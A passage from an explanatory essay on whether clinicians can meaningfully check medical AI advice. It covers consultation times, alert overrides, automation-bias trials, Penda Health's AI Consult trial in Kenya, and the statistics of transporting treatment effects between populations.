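|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 21.5 minutes | 9% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 10.0 minutes | 20% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 9.8 minutes | 20% |
| Low-income countries | 8.6 minutes | 23% |
| Kenyan referral hospital | 4.3 minutes | 47% |

The low-income average is uncertain because it comes from four studies, compared with 124 for high-income countries, and mixes doctors with nurses, pharmacists and others. The gap itself still looks real. In two models that covered only doctors, visits in high-income and upper-middle-income countries were about 6 and 9 minutes longer than in poorer ones. Murphy and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found about half the world's population gets five minutes or less with a primary care doctor.

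Clinicians in hospitals with electronic records already receive many messages. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count from one large academic health system, where inpatient staff received 53,106 pop-up alerts a month and spent about 71 hours handling them, or roughly five seconds on each. Clinicians would need more time than it takes to dismiss an alert to consider whether the risk estimate behind it came from the right population.

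Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. An override may be a justified decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes. At one medical centre that averaged 48 alerts per admission, a review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician there who dismissed all 48 would have been right about roughly 44 of them and missed the four or so that mattered. Clinics with few computers presumably have fewer alerts, so this burden probably falls mostly on richer health systems.

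Disagreeing with software can also take longer than agreeing with it. In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ analysis published in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, but rejecting it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. If that took five minutes, it would use more than half of an average visit in a low-income country. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that patients cannot rely on clinicians as a failsafe when those clinicians are already at the limits of their time and attention.

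In a *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026 (extracts in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues say that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have extraordinarily large patient loads. They say that oversight that relies on someone always being available is unrealistic there and may even add to the risk.

That is true of some places, but the evidence on patient loads is more mixed than the viewpoint implies. Sheffel, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Human resource challenges in health systems*, analysed surveys of 8,916 health facilities in ten African countries from 2013 to 2019. They found that caseloads varied widely within and between countries, and were low in many places. *Clinical process quality of antenatal care in low and middle-income countries* reports about 10 consultations a day per skilled provider across 13 countries. At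 15 minutes each, these would take two and a half hours. Providers have other duties, but many seem to have time to check a recommendation.

Some of this spare time exists because people who need care don't get to a clinic. *Bridging Hypertension Care Shortfalls Between Provider Capacity and Patient Needs* compared the number of visits that people with high blood pressure need with the number that staff could provide. If each patient needed one visit a month, many countries in Africa, Asia and South America could not provide enough visits for this condition alone, whether doctors or other health workers provided the care. So if decision support brought more patients into treatment, the spare time could soon disappear.

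A more basic problem is that a clinic may have nobody to check the software's output. Sheffel and colleagues found that about half of health centres and health posts had one clinical worker or none, and that about 35% of health workers were absent on unannounced visits. If a health post's only clinician is away that often, nobody can approve the output on roughly one day in three. Mandatory review could then add to the risk, because patients would have to wait or go without care. Many of the workers who were present also knew very little about standard maternal and child conditions, so they might not recognise a bad recommendation even with plenty of time.

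More money could ease the staffing problem by letting health systems hire some unemployed health workers as reviewers. According to WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify*, the African region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, yet about 943,000 trained health workers there were unemployed in 2024. But a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says reviewers need knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene, as well as time.

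### What one clinician can learn from patients

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, observes that much of the governing of medical AI falls to the individual provider, who presumably knows the patient and the local health system. But a clinician who knows both well may still be unable to tell that a predicted risk is wrong.

In the thrombosis example, the software predicts a 10% risk of a clot for patients with a 5% baseline risk who take the drug. If the true risk is 6%, a clinician who treats 20 such patients should expect about one clot instead of the predicted two. The clinician would see no clots 12% of the time if the software is right and 29% of the time if the true risk is 6%, so even 20 patients without a clot would be only weak evidence against the prediction.

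The usual standard for a trial is a 5% chance of a false alarm (counting errors in both directions) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If p₀ is the predicted risk and p₁ is the true risk, the number of patients needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.06, this gives

n = [1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.237]² / 0.04² ≈ 390

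In a group of 390 patients, the software's predicted risk of 10% implies 39 clots, with a standard deviation of about 6. A total of 27 or fewer would be surprising enough to count as evidence against the prediction. If the true risk is 6%, the expected total is about 23, and the total will be 27 or fewer about 80% of the time. If the predicted risk is 6% and the true risk is 10%, the same formula gives a group size of about 320 patients.

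A clinician who does ten consultations a day for 250 days a year does 2,500 a year. If one in every hundred involves a new patient with this baseline risk who starts this drug, the clinician sees 25 such patients a year and needs more than 15 years to see 390. A hundred clinicians who pooled their records could reach that number in two months, which is the basic reason to monitor predictions across sites.

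The clinician also has to find out what happened to every patient. Suppose the 10% prediction is correct, but four in ten patients who get a clot go to a different hospital and the clinician never hears about it. The clinician's records will then show a risk of 6%. Even after 15 years of careful counting, the clinician would wrongly conclude that the software overestimates the risk.

Big errors show up much sooner. If the software predicts 10% and the true risk is 40%, about a dozen patients are enough to meet the same standard. Personal experience is therefore a reasonable check on wildly wrong predictions, provided clinicians learn the outcomes, but a poor one on errors of a few percentage points, which can easily change the treatment decision.

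### What local staff notice immediately

Local staff can notice some mismatches without any counting. In the antenatal study of 13 countries, only 53% of facilities were connected to the electric grid and 48% had piped water. On average, a facility had 66% of the essential equipment for antenatal care. If software recommends a test that needs a machine the clinic doesn't own, or a drug the pharmacy has never stocked, the nurse will know at once that the clinic can't provide it.

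This is a good reply to the argument so far, and a strong reason to give local staff the power to reject the software's recommendations. Local knowledge doesn't have to be precise to be useful, and rejecting an impossible recommendation takes seconds.

Clinicians' knowledge of their own clinic is a better reason to consult them when setting up the software than to make them approve every output. If a clinic doesn't own the machine for a test, somebody could enter that fact once and the software could stop recommending the test. Reviewing individual cases helps more with things that change quickly, such as whether a drug is in stock.

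Missing equipment can also cause an error that local staff won't notice. Suppose a risk model needs a blood test that the clinic can't do, and the software substitutes the average result from the source population. The prediction will look normal. The nurse knows that nobody did the test, but may not know what number the software used instead.

### Could software do the analyst's work?

If people can't make all these judgements by hand, perhaps AI could make most of them. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Copilots to Generate Causal Evidence*, Petersen, Alaa and colleagues suggest a "copilot" that would guide researchers through a *causal analysis*, an attempt to work out what a treatment does rather than just what tends to accompany it. They have good reason to want one, because analysts currently do this work by hand, which is slow, laborious and prone to error.

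The copilot would first help a researcher turn a question into an imaginary experiment. It would then help turn knowledge of the setting into explicit assumptions, write and test the statistical plan and code, and interpret the results. A person would stay in the loop throughout. Petersen and colleagues hope that such systems could eventually support personalised decisions at the point of care.

For our purposes, the hardest of these steps is choosing the assumptions. Researchers often write them down as a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Matthay, Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Causal Research in Epidemiology*, review two ways AI could help draw one. A language model can summarise what the scientific literature says about each possible arrow, or an algorithm can search for graphs that fit a dataset.

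They found language models unreliable at summarising literature, partly because the models invented facts and references. This finding may be out of date, since it concerns models from around the time of GPT-4 and later ones are much more capable. Even with better models, the data itself would still be a problem, because several different graphs can fit the same dataset equally well.

For example, suppose that patients who live far from a clinic are more likely to die of a disease, but that distance makes no difference among patients whose disease was at the same stage at diagnosis. Distance might delay diagnosis, and late diagnosis might cause death. The same pattern would appear if death caused late diagnosis and late diagnosis caused distance, or if late diagnosis caused both of the others. Without further assumptions, no amount of data on these three variables alone can distinguish between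 the three explanations. Anyone who knows that death comes after diagnosis can rule out the second, and a language model surely could too.

Local facts are harder to obtain than general medical knowledge. A copilot may identify antibiotic resistance as important, but it can't provide the rate of resistance in a district where nobody has tested for it. Matthay and colleagues conclude that AI cannot yet fully automate the steps of a causal analysis, and recommend that investigators use it for a first pass through the literature and then check the results.

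Checking still takes time. If a copilot cut the analyst's work from an hour to six minutes per judgement, 500,000 judgements would take 25 working years instead of 250. But the analyst would spend those years approving a machine's output at high speed, much like the clinician with the pop-up alerts. A single copilot could also make the same mistake in all 100 populations, whereas separate analysts would make different ones.

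Researchers can measure how well language models choose causal assumptions. Petersen and colleagues present their copilot as speculation and report no test of it. A fair test would use treatments that researchers have tried in two populations. The copilot and a group of epidemiologists would each be given the results from one population, state their assumptions and predict the results in the other. The test should also include predictions from a simple rule, such as a constant risk ratio, because a copilot that can't beat the rule isn't worth checking. The results to be predicted would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might have memorised them.

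A more ambitious idea is to build medical models that adapt to a new population, specialty or hospital while in use, without retraining. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) call this *context-switching* in *One Patient, Many Contexts*. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays in a large teaching hospital would adapt to a clinic with much less data about each patient.

Li and colleagues are trying to prevent what they call *contextual errors*, in which an output looks right given the medical record but is wrong because of something missing from it. One common cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. They explain why the current remedies don't scale well:

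- *Prompting* means describing the local situation to the model in words. How well it works depends on the user's clinical knowledge and spare time, and staff in emergency departments and rural clinics have little chance to keep rewording a question.
- *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on local examples. Somebody has to collect and label them, the model may get worse at other tasks, and privacy concerns often prevent hospitals from passing a model trained on their patients to the next hospital.
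- *Retrieval* means letting the model look things up in a database. This only works if the database has good information about the place in question, which is harder to get for poor regions and less widely used languages.

Context-switching is still a proposal, and a model that changes its behaviour in each setting would need to be checked in each one. Checking a single predicted risk of 10% against a possible true risk of 6% takes about 390 patients, so doing this separately in 100 populations would take about 39,000, for only one treatment and one outcome. Li and colleagues accept that nobody can train a model on every combination of specialty, population and workflow, and they hope that broader testing will reveal where models fail.

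They also say that context-switching applies existing knowledge flexibly rather than acquiring new knowledge, which limits how much it could help the places with the least data. A model adapting to Malawi can use whatever researchers have recorded about the country. If nobody has measured the baseline risk of thrombosis there, the model will have to use a figure from another country, as a human analyst would.

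## What happens when clinicians check machine advice

Some wrong predictions will therefore reach clinics, whether a person or a machine chose the assumptions behind them, and the reviewing clinician is supposed to catch them. Researchers have tested how well clinicians do this, usually by giving them cases with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes wrong, often because the researchers deliberately made it so.

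To interpret these experiments, we need to know how the clinician would have judged the case without the advice. Suppose the software wrongly suggests heart failure in a patient with pneumonia. A doctor who had already diagnosed pneumonia and sticks to it has caught the software's error. A doctor who already suspected heart failure and accepts the suggestion would probably have made the same mistake anyway. The advice does the most damage when a doctor who had correctly diagnosed pneumonia abandons that diagnosis. This is the main danger of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence.

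### Wrong suggestions from a supposed AI

The clearest figures in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

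| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing good advice, because the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. Real products may also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Fewer errors would then reach patients, but radiologists would have less reason to stay alert for them.

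The main problem may be wrong advice in general, rather than advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A specialist on the phone who is sometimes wrong might do similar damage, although one specialist advises on far fewer patients than a software product does.

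Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, which is a problem in places where non-specialists provide most of the care.

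An earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues tested one possible remedy, showing clinicians why the software reached its conclusion. The study used *vignettes*, short written descriptions of patients, and included a systematically biased model, one that repeats the same kind of mistake. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), this model's recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The finding is especially relevant to software used across borders, because a baseline risk taken from the wrong country also produces errors in a consistent direction.

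Language models can explain their answers in words, which might work better than highlighting part of an image. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested this with physicians diagnosing rare blood diseases. The physicians answered alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the main odds ratio runs from about 6 to almost 6,000.

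### Planted errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

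Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group given errors.

These averages include the three cases in which neither group saw planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably greater among those who read the bad advice.

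The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by flawed AI advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, since everyone took it, or that the flawed advice was worse than none, since no group worked without AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares each physician's answers without and with a language model's help. With help, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 46 physicians and 736 answers. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time, but those who had been right gave up their correct answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong.

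A larger set of decisions comes from pathologists examining lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) classified 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI assistance. In 477 of them, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. The model was wrong in only 120:

| Pathologist's final diagnosis when the model was wrong | Number |
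|---|---|
| Correct | 26 |
| Same error as the model, and already wrong without AI | 81 |
| Same error as the model, but correct without AI | 12 |
| Some other error | 1 |

In those 120 cases, the pathologists started with at most 39 correct diagnoses (the 26, the 12 and possibly the 1) and abandoned 12, or at least 30% of them. That is close to the rate among the 46 physicians. The 12 abandoned diagnoses were few compared with the 477 corrections mainly because the model was rarely wrong.

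All of these experiments also made the reviewer's task easier than it can be in practice, because a careful reader had some chance of finding the right answer in the case itself. A clinician who is shown a risk of 10% when the true figure is 6% can't detect the error from one patient's case, because it takes hundreds of patients to notice the difference.

### When the team beats both partners

These acceptance rates let us estimate how checking would work with a better or worse model. Let h be the physicians' accuracy without help, m the model's accuracy, a the share of correct advice they adopt when they were wrong, and r the share of wrong advice they resist when they were right. If physicians never drop a correct answer that the model agrees with, and never find the right answer when both were wrong, then

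assisted accuracy = h × m + h × (1 − m) × r + (1 − h) × m × a

This assumes the model's errors are independent of the physicians'. But both are probably wrong more often on the same hard cases, so the results are only approximate. For the 46 physicians, h = 0.708, a = 0.643 and r = 0.646.

| Model's accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Better than physicians alone (70.8%)? | Better than the model alone? |
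|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.7% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 72.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 76.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 85.2% | Yes | No |

The physicians and the model together diagnose more accurately than either does alone only when the model's accuracy is between about 57% and 81%. Below that range, the physicians would do better without the model. Above it, they override so much good advice that the model alone would be more accurate on average.

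Physicians using a model that is right 84% of the time would be right about 82.6% of the time, which is what the study observed. If the same model were right only half the time in another country, and physicians there trusted it just as much, they would do worse with it than without it. They might learn to trust it less, but only if they found out that it was wrong.

In a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, also found that clinicians with language models do better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic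 measures. The gain varied between models, study designs and types of case, and the risk of publication bias was substantial, so the true average gain may be smaller.

*Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that combining human expertise with AI gives better outcomes than either full automation or clinicians alone. The paper reviews the literature by theme and does not pool results. Its conclusion may hold for some of the systems it describes, but the 52-study analysis contradicts it as a general rule.

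Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

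In a later trial of patient-care tasks, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found clear gains in diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium*, neither trial showed that the physician and model together reliably beat the model alone. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and as they pass the top of the range in the table, average performance becomes a weaker reason to have someone check every answer. Checking then has to be justified by the cases where the model does unexpectedly badly, which are also the cases where bad advice does the most harm.

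### When the clinician supplies the data

Most of these studies give every participant the same case and advice. In practice, the clinician often decides what data the software receives. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that experiments with stored images differ from live ultrasound scanning, in which the operator selects the images for the AI.

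The way an image is taken can affect a model's accuracy. Li and Wang describe a test of a model on scanner and smartphone images of the same 100 slides of thyroid cells. Its AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.978 for the scanner images and 0.895 for the smartphone images. Training the model on images with varied colours raised the smartphone score to 0.960, so developers can fix some of these problems in advance. In a live scan, an operator who takes a poor image may get poor advice, and may be the person least able to recognise that the advice is poor.

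### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult, a language model tool, with clinicians treating real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda Health, a private company, runs the clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

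In AI Consult, the software checks the clinician, which reverses the usual arrangement. During each visit, GPT-4o read the clinician's notes and showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The clinician could follow the advice, change it or ignore it.

One officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a success in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box then appeared with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home.

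A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits. The odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Both differences were statistically significant.

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

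WEMU reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the raw counts show eight more failures with the tool. The direction changes only after adjustment, which may well be fair because patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If officers with the tool worked more often at clinics where treatment tends to fail, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. Anyone who quotes the 23% should say that it depends on a statistical model and could easily be due to chance.

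The trial showed better diagnoses but not fewer treatment failures, perhaps because it was too small to detect a reduction. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care. The panel judged what officers wrote down, and the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear change in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or how often they newly diagnosed high blood pressure, although those estimates were imprecise. Agweyu and colleagues, however, think there is strong evidence that care improved.

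The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was clinically justified in only 284 cases.

Officers disregarded at least part of some good advice without a good reason in at least 439 of the 716 unjustified decisions, even if the others included all 82 neutral or unsafe alerts and all 195 that officers followed in full. About 92% of the advice here was sound, so the officers lacked the excuse that clinicians had at the medical centre mentioned earlier, where 92% of alerts were clinically insignificant.

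*Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* (Sofi) describes an earlier study of almost 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, in which the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. At first, clinicians did not act on more than 35% of critical warnings. Two patients died who might have survived if clinicians had followed the alerts, and in one of these cases the clinician had ignored several red alerts.

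It is hard to know how far these results apply elsewhere, even within Kenya. Penda's clinics are urban and private, with regular audits and feedback for staff, and the tool was instructed to follow Kenyan guidelines. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the benefit might be greater in clinics with lower standards, where there is more to improve. But those clinics may also have nobody to notice when staff ignore the alerts.

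### Training, independent first readings and better screens

The Pakistani trial suggests that training is not a complete solution, but it could still help clinicians use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they have had AI training. If so, training might do more to reduce the waste of good advice that Goh and colleagues found than to reduce automation bias.

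Clinicians can also make their own judgement before they see the machine's. This gives them a position to defend, and it lets researchers count the correct judgements they abandon. Everett and colleagues tested AI as both the first and the second opinion. Clinicians did better with either order than with conventional resources, so they can apparently go first without losing the benefit. But judging first protects them only partly. The 46 physicians had already shown that they could answer correctly without help, and they still abandoned about 35% of their correct answers when the model wrongly disagreed.

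iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* describes a pilot in which software interpreted fever cases in four districts without showing its conclusions to the village health workers. After four months, the organisers reported very high agreement between the software and the workers but published no figures. The workers will see the AI's interpretation in the next phase. This order is good because workers couldn't have deferred to conclusions they hadn't seen. Their agreement with the software doesn't show that either was right, though, since both could make the same mistakes.

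Better screens might help clinicians decide when to trust the software, but the evidence on citations is a warning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians responded very differently to advice that came with a supporting citation:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after being wrong | 34% | 77% |
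| Resisted wrong advice after being right | 92% | 35% |

Supported and unsupported answers may have differed in other ways too, but the physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to believe an answer, right or wrong. A citation is only useful as a safeguard if somebody reads the source and checks that it applies to the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, so linking to a 30-page guideline may help less than quoting the one relevant sentence.

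Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences designed a trial of a more direct approach, which tells physicians how accurate the model usually is and uses a colour to show how confident they should be in each answer. The colours could direct attention to doubtful cases, but only if they identify those cases correctly. If the model is overconfident in a new population, it would mark wrong answers with a colour that signals high confidence.

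An early version of Penda's AI Consult, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, but the version in the trial checked every visit automatically. According to Sofi, managers also had to coach clinicians and track which alerts the clinicians ignored. That takes staff time, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in the earlier study came from the managers rather than the model.

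### Loss of skill

Daily use of the software may also weaken the judgement clinicians need to check it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this worry about tools like theirs and call for research into designs that keep clinicians thinking for themselves. Their trial did not test for this effect, because it lasted less than three months and officers who had the tool kept it throughout. A proper test would compare the same clinicians' work without AI before and after a long period of routine use.

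Measuring accuracy with the software switched on is a poor substitute for that test. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time and physicians' unaided accuracy falls from 70.8% to 60%. If they accept and reject advice at the same rates as the 46 physicians, the formula shows their assisted accuracy falling from about 82.6% to 78%. A hospital that monitored only assisted results would see less than half of the decline. It would discover the rest when the network went down or when the model gave poor advice for a particular group of patients.

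## Transporting a treatment effect by measuring how populations differ

Clinicians who review automated decisions can't be relied on to notice when a treatment effect has been wrongly carried over from another population, and one analyst would need centuries to tailor every conclusion by hand.

Statisticians and computer scientists can now do much of this work by calculation. An analyst writes down how two populations may differ, someone measures those differences, and a formula recalculates the effect for the target population. This is called *transporting* a result, and it relies on assumptions stated in advance.

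Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points in patients with mild disease and by 10 points in patients with severe disease. In the trial, 80% of patients had mild disease, so the average benefit was 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points. At a hospital that wants to use the result, only 40% of patients have mild disease. If each group benefits as much there as it did in the trial, the average benefit is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points. A hospital that relied on the trial's average would underestimate the benefit by almost half.

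### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general version of this calculation:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

- y is the outcome (here, death), x is the treatment and z is the patient's severity, or any set of characteristics recorded before treatment.
- P is a probability in the source population and P* is a probability in the target population.
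- The vertical bar means "among people with" or "given".
- do(x) means that somebody assigns treatment x to everyone, as a trial does within each of its groups. Simply observing who took the treatment is different, because doctors may give it mainly to the sickest patients.
- Σz means "add up over every value of z".

So the left side is the risk of death if everyone in the target population received treatment x. The right side takes the risk at each level of severity from the trial and the share of patients at that level from the target. Here are some invented risks that fit the example:

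| Disease | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Share of trial | Share of hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 8% | 80% | 40% |
| Severe | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

At the hospital, the risk with treatment is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 20% = 15.2%. The risk without it is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%, so treatment lowers the risk by 6.8 points. An analyst who knew the 22% and multiplied it by the trial's overall risk ratio (10.4% / 14%, or 0.74) would predict a benefit of 5.7 points, because the ratio also depends on the mix of patients.

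The formula holds if people with the same z and the same treatment have the same risk in both populations, and if the treatment doesn't change z. If z were blood pressure after a month on the drug, the analyst would need a different formula.

### Drawing a selection diagram

To decide whether the formula holds, Pearl and Bareinboim use a *selection diagram*, a causal graph that marks where two populations may differ. The diagram for the example has one arrow from severity to death and another from treatment to death. A small square with an arrow pointing to severity represents whatever makes severity differ between the trial and the hospital, such as patients arriving later in their illness.

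No square points to death, and this is the strongest claim in the diagram. It means that, given a patient's severity and treatment, the process leading to death is the same in both populations. A square means only that the populations might differ at that point, so a cautious analyst can always add more. But if every word had a square, the analyst could not rely on the populations sharing anything, and the trial would not help estimate the effect at the hospital.

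Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, presented an algorithm that uses a selection diagram to determine whether the trial results and observations of the target population are enough to calculate the effect there. If they are, it returns the correct formula. They proved that the algorithm never misses a case where transport is possible, so the difficult part is drawing the diagram.

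The data alone can't show where to put the squares that mark differences between populations, because different explanations can fit the same data. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles that records language skills but not age, and these skills turn out to differ in New York. The trial's result needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older and age affects how people respond to treatment, but not if they are the same age and merely learn languages earlier.

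The same problem could easily arise in medicine. Suppose the hospital has a more sensitive scanner and labels 60% of its patients "severe", although they are no sicker than the trial's patients. The square should then point to the label rather than the disease. The true benefit would be 3.6 points, not the 6.8 that the formula gives.

Mehrotra, Westreich and colleagues (2021), in *Transporting Subgroup Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials*, drew a selection diagram for a trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. The trial included 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in Brazil, Peru, Ecuador, South Africa, Thailand and the United States. The researchers wanted to know which groups would benefit most at clinics for young Latino patients in San Francisco and Chicago, and used a 2004 survey to represent those patients.

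The populations were very different. In the trial, 55% of participants were aged 18 to 25, compared with 18% of the San Francisco sample and 29% of the Chicago sample. About 59% had recently had receptive anal sex without a condom, compared with 24% in San Francisco and 30% in Chicago. Mehrotra and colleagues used the diagram to work out what to adjust for in each comparison. To compare men with transgender women, for example, they needed to adjust for age, education, number of partners, condom use, cocaine use and alcohol use.

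This list doesn't include how common HIV is among local partners. The same behaviour is riskier in a city where more partners have the virus, so the assumption that similar people face the same risk in Lima and Chicago is doubtful. But anyone who reads the list can raise this objection, and raising it would be much harder if an expert had given only a conclusion for Chicago.

Transporting an average benefit requires a weaker assumption than the formula does. Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis*, assume only that the difference made by treatment is the same for similar patients in both populations. In the example, the differences of 2 and 10 points have to be the same in both populations, but the 10% and 30% don't.

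This brings back the problem of choosing an effect measure, because assuming a constant difference and assuming a constant ratio lead to different results when untreated risks differ between populations. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that nobody can verify their weaker condition from a selection diagram alone, and Huitfeldt objects to the diagrams for related reasons.

### From the formula to an estimate

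Analysts use statistical models because patients differ in many ways at once, and a trial may contain only one or two people with a particular combination of characteristics.

In *outcome modelling*, the analyst uses the trial data to fit one model of the risk with treatment and another of the risk without it. The analyst then uses both models to predict the risk for every person in a sample from the target population, averages each set of predictions, and subtracts one average from the other. The people in the sample don't need to have taken the treatment or be followed up.

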